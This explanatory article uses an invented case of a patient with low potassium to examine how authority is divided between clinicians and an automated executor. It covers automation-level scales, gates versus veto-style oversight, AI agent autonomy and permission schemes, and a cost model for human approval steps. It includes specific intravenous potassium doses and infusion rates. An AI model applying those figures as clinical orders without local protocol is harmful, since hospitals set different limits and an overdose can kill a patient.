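# Dividing authority between people and automated systems in safety-critical decisions

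## What it means to divide authority over a procedure

When a person and an automated system share a procedure, dividing authority means settling which of them decides each step, which carries it out, and which can cancel it. This problem is part of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and the older literature calls it function allocation. The research developed in aviation around 1950, spread to power stations, chemical plants and cars, and now includes AI programs that order drugs or send messages on someone's behalf.

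*Intent* is what the person wants achieved, including the limits they would insist on if asked. A doctor who wants a patient's potassium corrected overnight may never mention that the treatment must not stop the heart, but that limit is still part of the intent. A *procedure* is an ordered set of steps that leads from a goal to a result, and the *executor* is the automated system that carries out some or all of it. *Concretisation* means turning a general request into one exact action by settling every detail the person left open. For example, "Give potassium" becomes 40 millimoles (mmol) in a litre of salt solution, given into a vein in the arm over four hours.

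### A patient with low potassium

The following case is invented, but its dosing limits come from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust's *Guideline for the Management of Hypokalaemia in Adults* (2026), which English doctors and nurses use on general wards. A doctor asks an automated system to bring a patient's low blood potassium (hypokalaemia) back to normal by morning without endangering the heart. The patient has heart disease, and the last blood test showed a potassium level of 2.8 mmol per litre. The system can read the patient's record, write orders and control an infusion pump. The procedure has seven steps.

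1. **Confirm the reading.** The trust counts 3.5 to 5.3 mmol per litre as normal. A reading of 2.8 is moderately low in most patients, but where there is heart disease the trust treats anything under 3.0 as severe.
2. **Check kidney function.** Damaged kidneys clear potassium poorly, so an ordinary dose can carry the patient past normal and into the opposite danger.
3. **Choose the route.** Tablets usually do for mild and moderate cases. Severe ones need potassium through a vein.
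4. **Set dose and rate.** The usual start is 40 mmol in a litre of fluid. The rate must not exceed 10 mmol an hour; the trust allows 20 only in an emergency, with mandatory heart monitoring. Through a peripheral cannula (a tube in a small vein, typically in the arm) the fluid may hold at most 40 mmol per litre.
5. **Programme the pump**, with exactly the figures from step 4.
6. **Watch the heart rhythm and retest.** Severe cases need continuous monitoring and a new blood test every one to four hours.
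7. **Stop**, either because the potassium is back in range or because something has gone wrong.

At 10 mmol an hour, the first bag takes four hours, and the patient can receive at most 100 mmol over a ten-hour night. That may not be enough to bring this patient up to 3.5. If it isn't, the deadline can't be met without putting the heart at risk. The doctor did not specify in the request which should take priority, though any doctor would know.

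Delay is also risky, because untreated low potassium can lead to life-threatening disturbances of the heart rhythm, according to *Treating acute hypokalaemia in adults*, from the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS), which also warns that an overdose of potassium can kill. Hospitals also set different limits on the infusion rate. The *potassium chloride* monograph from Southern Health, in Canada, permits 20 mmol an hour through a peripheral vein and 40 through a central one, with continuous heart monitoring above 15. An executor that used one hospital's maximum rate could therefore exceed the limit at another.

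### Deciding, carrying out and stopping

*Authority* is the right to decide on a step, to carry it out, or to stop it, and different parties can hold each of these rights. At step 5, the doctor might decide that the infusion may begin, the executor might start the pump, and the nurse at the bedside might be free to stop it without asking anyone. Alternatively, the executor might decide when to begin, the nurse might set the pump by hand, and the doctor might keep the right to call it off. Both arrangements are loosely called "shared control", but they fail in quite different ways.

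People and ordinary machinery have long divided authority in this way. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". The doors close automatically, and the operator neither decides nor performs the closing but can only interrupt it. In the nuclear power stations of the time, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards when a fault was extreme. The staff took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening faults entirely themselves.

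Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish deciding from stopping by the person's causal role. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change the result. Someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing has become routine. On scales that rank how much a machine does, the difference between a gate and a switch is just one more increment, but it determines what happens when the person fails to act. If the doctor at step 4 has fallen asleep, the patient goes untreated when the dose needs approval, but receives even a wrong dose when the doctor can only veto it.

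An *approval step* is a gate where the executor must wait for a person's consent. An *override* stops or replaces the other party's action while it is under way. Either a person or a machine can override the other.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still have some control over the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, in the potassium case, a hospital committee exercised its authority by setting the 10 mmol ceiling long before this patient arrived. Baum and Laux add that being in the right causal position is seldom enough, because the person also needs the information and the capacity to use it. For example, a nurse who has a stop button but can't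 see the heart trace has only nominal authority over step 6.

### Fitts's list

The usual starting point for deciding whether a person or a machine should take each step is to compare their abilities. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) contains such a comparison, written for the American board that was planning the future of air traffic control. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. They were considering four possible systems, ranging from full automation to control by people with better displays, and wanted general grounds for choosing among them.

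| What people did better | What the machines of 1951 did better |
|---|---|
| Detect very faint light or sound | Respond fast, and apply great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceive patterns in light or sound | Perform repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvise and adapt their procedures | Hold information briefly, then erase it completely |
| Store a great deal for years and recall what is relevant | Reason deductively, including computation |
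| Reason inductively, from cases to a principle | Do many different things at once |
| Exercise judgement | |

Some entries in the list were based on measurements. Experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Other entries, the group admitted, were little better than informed opinion. It also cautioned, about the whole list, that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do.

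The same chapter contains a warning that has held up better than the list. Fitts and the others concluded that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. They also concluded that people cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following events up to that moment. The group therefore proposed reversing the common arrangement, so that machines would monitor people and block dangerous mistakes. Railways already worked that way, with staff moving the trains and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. According to the foreword, readers might dispute the point, and the group asked for it to be tested in power plants and military lookout posts.

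### Supervisors and agents

Computers changed how tasks could be divided between people and machines. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) traces the field from 1940 to 1985. It began with the design of dials and knobs, moved on to mathematical models of the human operator, and then to computers that carry out a task while a person supervises. The supervisor states goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if you sense this, do that", and the machine executes them with its own sensors and motors.

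Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a manager and staff. As Sheridan and Hennessy describe it, the supervisor of an aircraft or a chemical plant repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns for the next time. The supervisor cannot follow every event in the system and often could not absorb them all anyway. Fitts's division still roughly held, with the computer handling routine work and the person handling unusual cases. In 1984, experts generally thought people were far better at unusual cases than any automatic controller, partly because nobody could specify what the controller should aim for.

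AI agents complicate that arrangement. An agent is a program built on a language model that plans a series of actions and performs them through software tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) observes that a person may give such a system a coarse objective and leave it to work out the steps. In the potassium case, the executor would then write the list of seven steps, and if it left out step 2, there would be no kidney check for anyone to approve. The paper therefore treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, and as needing clarity about intent and about where each party's role ends.

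One task in *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated hospital record system for testing agents, is close to the invented case. The agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement. The dosing rule calls for 10 mmol by mouth for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a reading of 2.8 leads to an order for 70 mmol. The clinician writes the instruction, but the hospital's system administrators supply the rule, so a third party has already settled most of step 4. For a low-risk patient, the dose is close to the 72 mmol a day that Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust recommends in tablets. The rule does not account for heart disease, so the patient with heart disease would get the same oral dose. That is the wrong route, since the trust considers tablets rarely adequate for such patients.

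Later tests require more actions from agents. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents read clinical notes and test results, then create drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. Only three of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench required a drug order, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) adds 15 tasks on potassium and magnesium replacement. These tests are simulations, and their tools can place an order but not carry it out, so they don't cover steps 5 to 7, which involve the pump and the bedside.

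### Why the list stopped being enough

Fitts's table assigned reading notes, recalling what is relevant and adapting a plan to people, but agents now do some of each. Those entries are easy to correct, but a comparison of abilities settles who should do a step only while one party is plainly worse at it. If the executor can do all seven steps as well as the ward staff, the table gives no reason to keep a person anywhere. The hospital may still have good reasons to do so, because someone must answer for the result and some errors cannot be undone. Tomašev and his colleagues include *reversibility*, the degree to which the effects of an action can be undone, among the properties that should govern delegation. A doctor can delete a drafted order for potassium but cannot take back potassium that has entered the patient's blood.

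In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) object to such lists on other grounds. A list implies that a machine can take over one piece of the work and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, they argue, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. If the executor sets the dose every night, the doctor's part in step 4 changes from calculating to checking, and a doctor who no longer calculates may well get worse at checking. Fitts's group had already noted in 1951 that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their manual flying skill. The criticism therefore applies more to the table, and to designers who used it as a recipe, than to the report around it. Fitts himself, in 1962, called the effort of making the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

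### When the person's part is to check

As machines take over more of the steps, the person is left mostly with approving, watching and stopping, and how useful that role is depends on how well the person judges the machine. *Over-reliance* is following a machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" in an influential 1997 paper, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research has found operators prone to both.

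Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a case of over-reliance and a case of under-reliance. When the automatic navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. On the ward, a nurse over-relies on the executor if she lets a rate of 40 mmol an hour stand because the executor entered it, and a doctor under-relies on it if he discards a correct dose and starts again while the patient waits. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance, but a nurse with six pumps to watch may have had no time to check the rate.

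Anyone who hands over a procedure like this one therefore has to settle three questions. The first is which steps the executor may complete alone and which should wait for a person. The second is how to preserve the doctor's intent, most of it unspoken, when a one-sentence request is turned into a number on a pump. The third is the *catch rate* when a person is at the gate or the switch, which is the share of the executor's wrong or dangerous actions that the check stops.

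## Scales that describe how much a machine does

Engineers have mostly described the division of work between a person and a machine with numbered scales, which run from a person working unaided to a machine working alone. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely. Because nobody then had the devices or the knowledge to build a fully automatic machine for such work, they looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of automation while a person kept the higher-level planning and decisions. Their scale sets out the options in ten levels.

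The table below paraphrases the condensed list that most later papers reprint. The right-hand column applies the list to step 4 of the potassium case, which is setting the dose and rate.

| Level | What the computer does | Setting the potassium dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor works out the dose alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The executor lists every dose and rate the hospital allows |
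| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the two or three that suit this patient |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 40 mmol at 10 mmol an hour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It places the order once the doctor agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It places the order after ten minutes unless the doctor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It places the order and notifies the doctor |
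| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The doctor learns of the order by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The doctor may or may not hear of the order |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The doctor has no part in the order |

The scale measures more than one quantity. From level 2 to level 4, the computer leaves the person fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer waits for the person's consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

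The original scale was more precise than the short list that replaced it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it filled three pages and broke each level into elementary functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. The human's and the computer's functions had separate columns, with arrows showing which functions had to wait for others. Its title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The short list dropped the human's column, and engineers later applied it to whole systems. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

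### Rating four kinds of work separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the idea of levels but applies it separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A system can then be highly automated in one kind of work and barely automated in another. The paper offers the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

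The seven potassium steps fit the model as follows. The right-hand column is only one possible arrangement, and another hospital might choose differently.

| Step | Kind of work | A possible degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the reading | Gathering | High: the executor takes the result from the record |
| 2. Check kidney function | Gathering and analysing | Medium: it flags a decline, and the doctor interprets it |
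| 3. Choose the route | Choosing | Low: it sets out the case for tablets and for a vein |
| 4. Set dose and rate | Choosing | Medium: it proposes figures, and the doctor approves them |
| 5. Programme the pump | Acting | High: it enters the approved figures |
| 6. Watch the heart rhythm and retest | Gathering and analysing | High for the heart trace, low for drawing blood |
| 7. Stop | Choosing and acting | High: it stops the pump, then tells the nurse |

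No single number describes this executor, because it stops the infusion without asking anyone but can't settle the route. Rating each kind of work separately also leaves out how the kinds affect each other. Johnson and colleagues ask whether getting the options is really a lower level of autonomy than selecting one, if the party that gets them can also filter them and the other can't know what is missing. On the ward, the doctor formally chooses the route at step 3, but the executor has already shaped that choice if it passed over a poor kidney result at step 2.

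### Naming the level after the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang present a scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To keep everything else constant, they imagine the same agent with the same tools at each level, and each time the user asks it for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

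1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request.
2. Collaborator: the two draw up a plan and divide the tasks between them. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for guidance along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
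4. Approver: the agent comes back only when it meets an obstacle it can't clear, needs a password, or wants consent for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a weak agent run unattended on a simple, narrow task. A hospital could therefore let the executor order potassium by itself for low-risk patients and require a doctor's consent for everyone else, without changing the underlying model.

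Some AI companies' safety policies set risk thresholds according to whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues object that an agent that needs one click of approval to do the same task is about as risky but would fall below the threshold.

Measuring autonomy separately from capability is harder than defining it separately. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. A user then gives it more help in each round until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help that suffices determines the agent's level. But an agent might fail the first round because it can't do the tasks, or because its developer built it to wait for a user. The test would assign a lower level in either case, so the result would depend partly on capability.

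### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use one scale for what a system can do and another for what it is allowed to do. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for its internal reviews. Capability runs from C1, for systems such as a pattern-recognition model, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1, where people do the work and call on the system for single tasks, to A5, where they set policies in advance and the system decides everything within them. Reviewers rate capability first, which limits the permission level, and then look for a level within that limit at which the company accepts the risk. If the risk is too high even at A1, developers must redesign the system.

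The paper describes two systems in use. One repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can find a gap, diagnose the cause and launch a repair, which puts it at C4. The company holds it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair can corrupt data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, where staff have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

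Both schemes separate ability from permission, but they treat weak systems differently. Feng and colleagues would let a limited agent work alone if its task were narrow enough. Zheng and colleagues accept this in principle, but their table caps each system's permission level at the number of its capability level, so a C1 system can never rise above A1. Their scheme adds a procedure for choosing the level, which they say the five user roles lack. They also say the two deployments demonstrate that the scheme manages risk effectively. This claim is too strong, because they report no figures on errors or incidents under this arrangement or any other.

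### Why "human in the loop" is ambiguous

At level A3, the ExxonMobil scheme allows an action if a person approves it beforehand, if someone can reverse it, or if other safeguards limit the damage. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate in the first case but only a switch in the other two, where the action goes ahead by default. Sheridan and Verplank's scale makes the same distinction between level 5, where the computer needs approval, and level 6, where it only allows time for a veto.

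Baum and Laux formally call a gate's involvement "constitutive" and a switch's "corrective". They would reserve "human in the loop" for the first and use "human on the loop" for the second.

People use "human in the loop" both when a system needs a person's input and when it proceeds unless a person intervenes. Computer scientists apply the term to an annotator who labels examples for which a learning program's predictions are uncertain, and also to a manager who could in theory overrule an automated hiring recommendation. A hospital that promises a human in the loop for potassium orders might likewise mean that a doctor must sign each one, or only that a nurse can stop the pump.

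The same confusion affects the law. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers commonly read it as requiring a person to take part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux interpret as corrective. An official who approves every case without looking might satisfy the wording of Article 22 without overseeing anything. Someone who can only intervene, but is prepared and informed enough to do it well, may protect people better.

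Corrective involvement also depends on timing. For Baum and Laux, the person must be able to act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A pharmacist who reviews a batch of orders before the hospital releases them can still stop a wrong dose of potassium, but auditing the orders a week later, after the patient has received it, can only improve future ones.

A person's causal position also does not show how independent their judgement is. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to judge danger in patients the way the system predicts it. The clinician can still override the system, but is less likely to notice something it was not built to detect.

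### The objection from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues have a more basic complaint, calling the concept of levels "incomplete and insufficient" for designing teams of people and machines. They argue that it doesn't adequately account for interdependence, the ways each party's work relies on what the other supplies.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy that a single scale combines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to operate without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does in a living room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which NASA's Mars rover largely lacked because engineers on Earth controlled it tightly. Johnson and colleagues apply the distinction to a computer at level 6 that finds the options, selects one and carries it out, all at a person's request. The computer is fully self-sufficient because it can do the whole task, but it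 has no self-directedness because it works entirely under the person's direction. Calling it six-tenths autonomous therefore describes neither its self-sufficiency nor its self-directedness.

The rating also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, could follow a road but couldn't cope with traffic. They were partly autonomous on the contest course but would have been fully autonomous on an empty road. Almost any machine rates as fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough, as an infusion pump does when its task is to deliver 10 mmol an hour.

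Levels also encourage designers to think of work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. In the original table, the computer at level 6 informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that someone is watching while it works, yet the list of functions doesn't include stopping. In the potassium case, the nurse likewise has to watch the heart trace (step 6) while the pump is running (step 5). A level for the pump doesn't indicate whether she can see the trace.

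Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, repeat these criticisms and add one that conflicts with the ExxonMobil scheme. Because failure would have been so expensive, NASA did not let its early rovers use all their abilities, which Bradshaw and colleagues count as under-reliance. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar gap, with much the same reason behind it, as a deliberate choice, not a defect. Neither pair of ratings can show who is right, because that depends on how often the machine would go wrong if left alone and how much harm it would do.

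The most prominent institution to reject levels was the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them. The board's task force had reviewed many studies of levels funded by the department and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. An unmanned aircraft can be at several levels at once, because a mission involves many simultaneous functions, each with its own division of work between person and computer. The task force also found that military programmes were treating each higher level as the next target. In its view, this drew attention away from the displays and tools that let operators confirm what the machine is doing, and produced brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed.

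This was the judgement of an expert panel, which did not compare systems designed with levels against systems designed without them. The judgement wasn't entirely independent of the other critics, since the report cites earlier work by David Woods, who co-wrote the 2013 article. Support of a different kind comes from a journal debate that David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, opened with a paper on the problems of such models. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models did little to predict performance. Their claim covers more than levels, and the analysis behind it was still in preparation. If the claim holds, knowing a system's level would be little help in predicting how well its operators will perform.

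### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues propose instead that the designer record, for each part of a task, what the person does, what the computer does, and what each depends on the other for. In their level 6 example, a person who approves an action needs to know the action, the reasoning behind it, and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the approval and any constraints on what it may do. The same analysis of the potassium dose might produce this table.

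| Part of the task | What the staff depend on the executor for | What the executor depends on the staff for |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the options | Knowing whether it can reach the patient's record | The request, and news from the bedside that the record lacks |
| Selecting a dose | The options, their ranking and the reasons for it | Knowing that the heart's safety comes before the morning deadline |
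| Approving and starting | The exact dose and rate, with the executor's confidence in them | Consent, and any lower limit for this patient |
| Reporting | How much has gone in, and whether the target is still within reach | Whom to tell, when and how |

The design now includes the priority of the heart over the deadline, which the doctor left unstated in the original request. Saying that step 4 operates at level 5 would have left this priority out.

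Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning the work can't proceed without them. For example, the pump doesn't start until the doctor consents. Others are soft, meaning they help but aren't required. The infusion would run without a progress report, but the report lets a nurse see at two in the morning that the patient won't reach 3.5 by breakfast. Johnson and colleagues observe that soft support separates great teams from good ones, and that researchers had paid it too little attention.

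*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) developed the analysis into a design method. Slides from IHMC (2017), the research institute where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, link interdependence to three requirements: each party must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). The Defense Science Board's replacement for levels is looser but has a similar purpose. The Board asks designers to state which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, how that division changes between phases of a mission and ranks of command, and what they are trading away, such as the ability to adapt to surprises in return for better performance in expected conditions.

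This takes much more work than assigning a number. The example covers one simple decision, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the tables grow far more complex beyond that. A hospital would need a table for each of the seven steps, and would have to revise them whenever it changed the pump, the staffing or the executor.

### What scales are still good for

The main argument for keeping scales is their brevity. Even the Defense Science Board accepted that Sheridan's levels were meant to provide a vocabulary for how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. At ExxonMobil, the people who review AI systems include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, and Zheng and colleagues found five levels detailed enough to be useful and simple enough for everyone to apply. They define the permission levels by who decides and who supervises, so that the definitions stay valid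 when a new model comes out. They also state where the fault is likely to lie at each level. At A4, for instance, they expect more failures to come from the original design than from mistakes in carrying it out. This partly answers the criticism that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, which Kaber noted, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

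Feng and colleagues propose using their levels for certification. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with evidence that the agent never operates above a stated level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate. The certificate would cover only that combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew it. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to this one. They could tell, for example, that a group made up entirely of level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign the work.

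Car makers and regulators already communicate using the levels of driving automation, a scale from the engineering body SAE. An article in Technology and Society accepts that people need shared terms to describe and compare new technologies, but objects to using the SAE levels as a plan for innovation, because a scale that points in one direction gives no reason to want its endpoint.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what people use the scales for. A certificate sets a ceiling, which doesn't require describing every way a doctor and an executor rely on each other. But a single ceiling for the whole agent is too coarse for a ward. An executor that acts alone only to stop the pump could hold the same certificate as one that acts alone in setting the dose, where a mistake is far more dangerous. Sheridan and Verplank's original scale avoids this problem because it applies to a single step.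 A nurse can work out who must act and when from "level 5 for the dose, level 7 for stopping", but not from "a level 5 executor".

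## Choosing which steps the machine may complete alone

A rule such as "level 5 for the dose" records where a hospital has put the gate, but the hospital still needs grounds for putting it there. Most of those grounds lie in the step itself. Tomašev and colleagues, in their February 2026 paper for Google DeepMind, list eleven properties of a task that bear on how far anyone should hand it over. Five matter most here:

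- Criticality is how important the task is and how bad the consequences of failure would be.
- Uncertainty is how unclear the surroundings, the inputs or the chances of success are.
- Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the result.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.
- Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference as opposed to fact.

The other six are complexity, duration, cost, required resources, constraints, and contextuality, meaning how much sensitive background the executor has to see.

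Applied to the potassium procedure, the five properties might come out like this.

| Step | Criticality | Uncertainty | Verifiability | Reversibility | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the reading | High | Low, unless someone mislabelled the sample | High: repeat the test | Full | None |
| 2. Check kidney function | High | Medium: it may have worsened since the last test | High for the figure, lower for its meaning | Full | Low |
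| 3. Choose the route | High | Low for this patient | High, against the guideline | Full until treatment starts | Low |
| 4. Set dose and rate | High | Medium: patients respond differently | High for the limits, low for the response | Full until the pump starts | Some: the heart against the deadline |
| 5. Programme the pump | High | Low | High: compare two sets of figures | None once potassium is in the blood | None |
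| 6. Watch the heart and retest | High | High | Medium | None for a missed warning | Low |
| 7. Stop | High if late, low if early | Medium | High | An early stop is easy to reverse, a late one is not | Some: how close to normal is enough |

The steps differ much more in reversibility than in criticality, since a mistake at almost any of them could hurt the patient. A doctor can correct an error in steps 1 to 4 with only a few minutes' delay, because nothing the executor does reaches the patient until the pump starts. A single approval step just before then guards against errors in all four steps, provided the doctor sees the reading, the kidney result and the choice of route along with the dose. A doctor who sees only "40 mmol at 10 mmol an hour" may approve a correctly calculated dose that is based on another patient's blood test.

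Unlike starting the pump, the executor can stop it without consent, because potassium would keep flowing while it waited. If the stop proves unnecessary, the patient loses some time and the nurse can restart the pump. Restarting is a new commitment, so it should require consent again.

When a result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator keep splitting the task until each part can be checked with an available test. Step 4 is easy to split because a few lines of ordinary code can confirm that the rate and concentration are within the hospital's limits, leaving the doctor to judge whether the usual dose suits this patient. Splitting can also make each irreversible step smaller. If the doctor approves one bag at a time, each approval commits the patient to 40 mmol instead of as much as 100 mmol for the whole night, and the doctor can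 see a new blood test before approving the next bag.

However, each split adds work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip the whole process, because arranging and checking them would take more effort than they are worth. They don't say where the cutoff is, or what to do with a step that scores well on one property and badly on another.

### A table that assigns oversight to tasks

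*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a form of oversight to each type of task. It grades tasks by how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much formal accountability the result carries. Its table has five tiers, and the last column adds parts of the potassium case to them.

| Tier | Their examples | Where people come in | In the potassium case |
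|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, compiling code | Writing and reviewing the specification beforehand | Keeping the rate within the limit |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Content triage, risk screening | Auditing samples | Flagging poor kidney results across a hospital |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Driving, long-running agents | Spaced checkpoints, and a check before irreversible actions | The whole night's treatment |
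| 4. Goal-generating | Policy goals, research agendas | Setting and revising the goal, with AI as adviser | Putting the heart before the deadline |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | Signing, where the rules require an answerable person | The prescription |

One task can belong to several tiers, as this one does. Both schemes include verifiability and irreversibility, and contested goals in one correspond roughly to subjectivity in the other. Li and colleagues do not grade uncertainty separately, but they add accountability, which the DeepMind list covers only indirectly, through legal constraints. This changes how step 4 is treated, because a dose that software could verify completely would still need a prescriber's signature if the law required one. But tier 5 applies only where a rule already requires a signature, so it is little help to a hospital or legislature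 deciding whether to create such a rule.

For long tasks, Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps can run between checks. If each step has a probability of at least *s* of being right when the earlier ones were, then *n* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *s* to the power *n*. To keep that probability at or above a target *t*, a designer can allow at most ln *t* / ln *s* steps between checks, rounded down. In their example, *s* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, which allows 13 steps. A ward would want a much higher target. At *t* = 0.99, an executor that gets 99% of steps right needs a check after every step, while one that gets 99.9% right could go ten steps, which is longer than the whole potassium procedure.

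Li and colleagues also give figures that cast some doubt on frequent checking. In their example, a task has 100 steps and each check repairs 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that at least one check lets an error through is up to 3.8% with eight checkpoints and about 1% with a single check at the end. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a later checkpoint may catch what an earlier one missed, but each extra check is another chance to miss something. They leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile. The best reason for having them is to prevent harm that would be done before the final check, which again depends on reversibility.

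### What an approval step is worth

Neither scheme shows when a check costs more than it saves, but a simple calculation of expected costs can. Let *p* be the chance that the executor's action is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. People can later undo a share *r* of that loss, so without a check the average loss per action is *p·L·*(1 − *r*). An approval step with catch rate *c* removes that fraction of it. The reviewer also wrongly refuses a share *f* of the correct actions, at a cost *D* each, and every review costs *k* in time and delay. The value of the approval step, per action, is therefore:

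V = p·c·L·(1 − r) − (1 − p)·f·D − k

Suppose the executor is wrong once in 100 actions, and each wrong action is irreversible and loses 1,000 units. Each review uses 2 units, and the reviewer never refuses a correct action. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors saves 9 units per action, for a net gain of 7. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only 1.36, for a net loss of 0.64. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 20% of the errors. The table changes one assumption at a time.

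| Change from the first case | Value per action |
|---|---|
| None (catch rate 90%) | +7 |
| Catch rate falls to 13.6% | −0.64 |
| Someone can undo 80% of the loss | −0.2 |
| Reviewer refuses 5% of correct actions, at 100 units each | +2.05 |
| Executor is wrong once in 1,000 actions | −1.1 |

On the ward, the third row is like a draft order, and the first row is like a pump that is already running. The fourth row also matters, because refusing a correct dose leaves a patient with heart disease untreated.

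The last row shows that as the executor improves, even an excellent reviewer stops being worth the expense, in this example once errors fall below about one in 450. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a scheme for teams that share work with AI, also describes oversight as harder to justify as AI improves, but concludes that it becomes more necessary, partly because reviewers get out of practice. In the formula's terms, *c* falls along with *p*, so a hospital can't measure the catch rate once and assume it will last.

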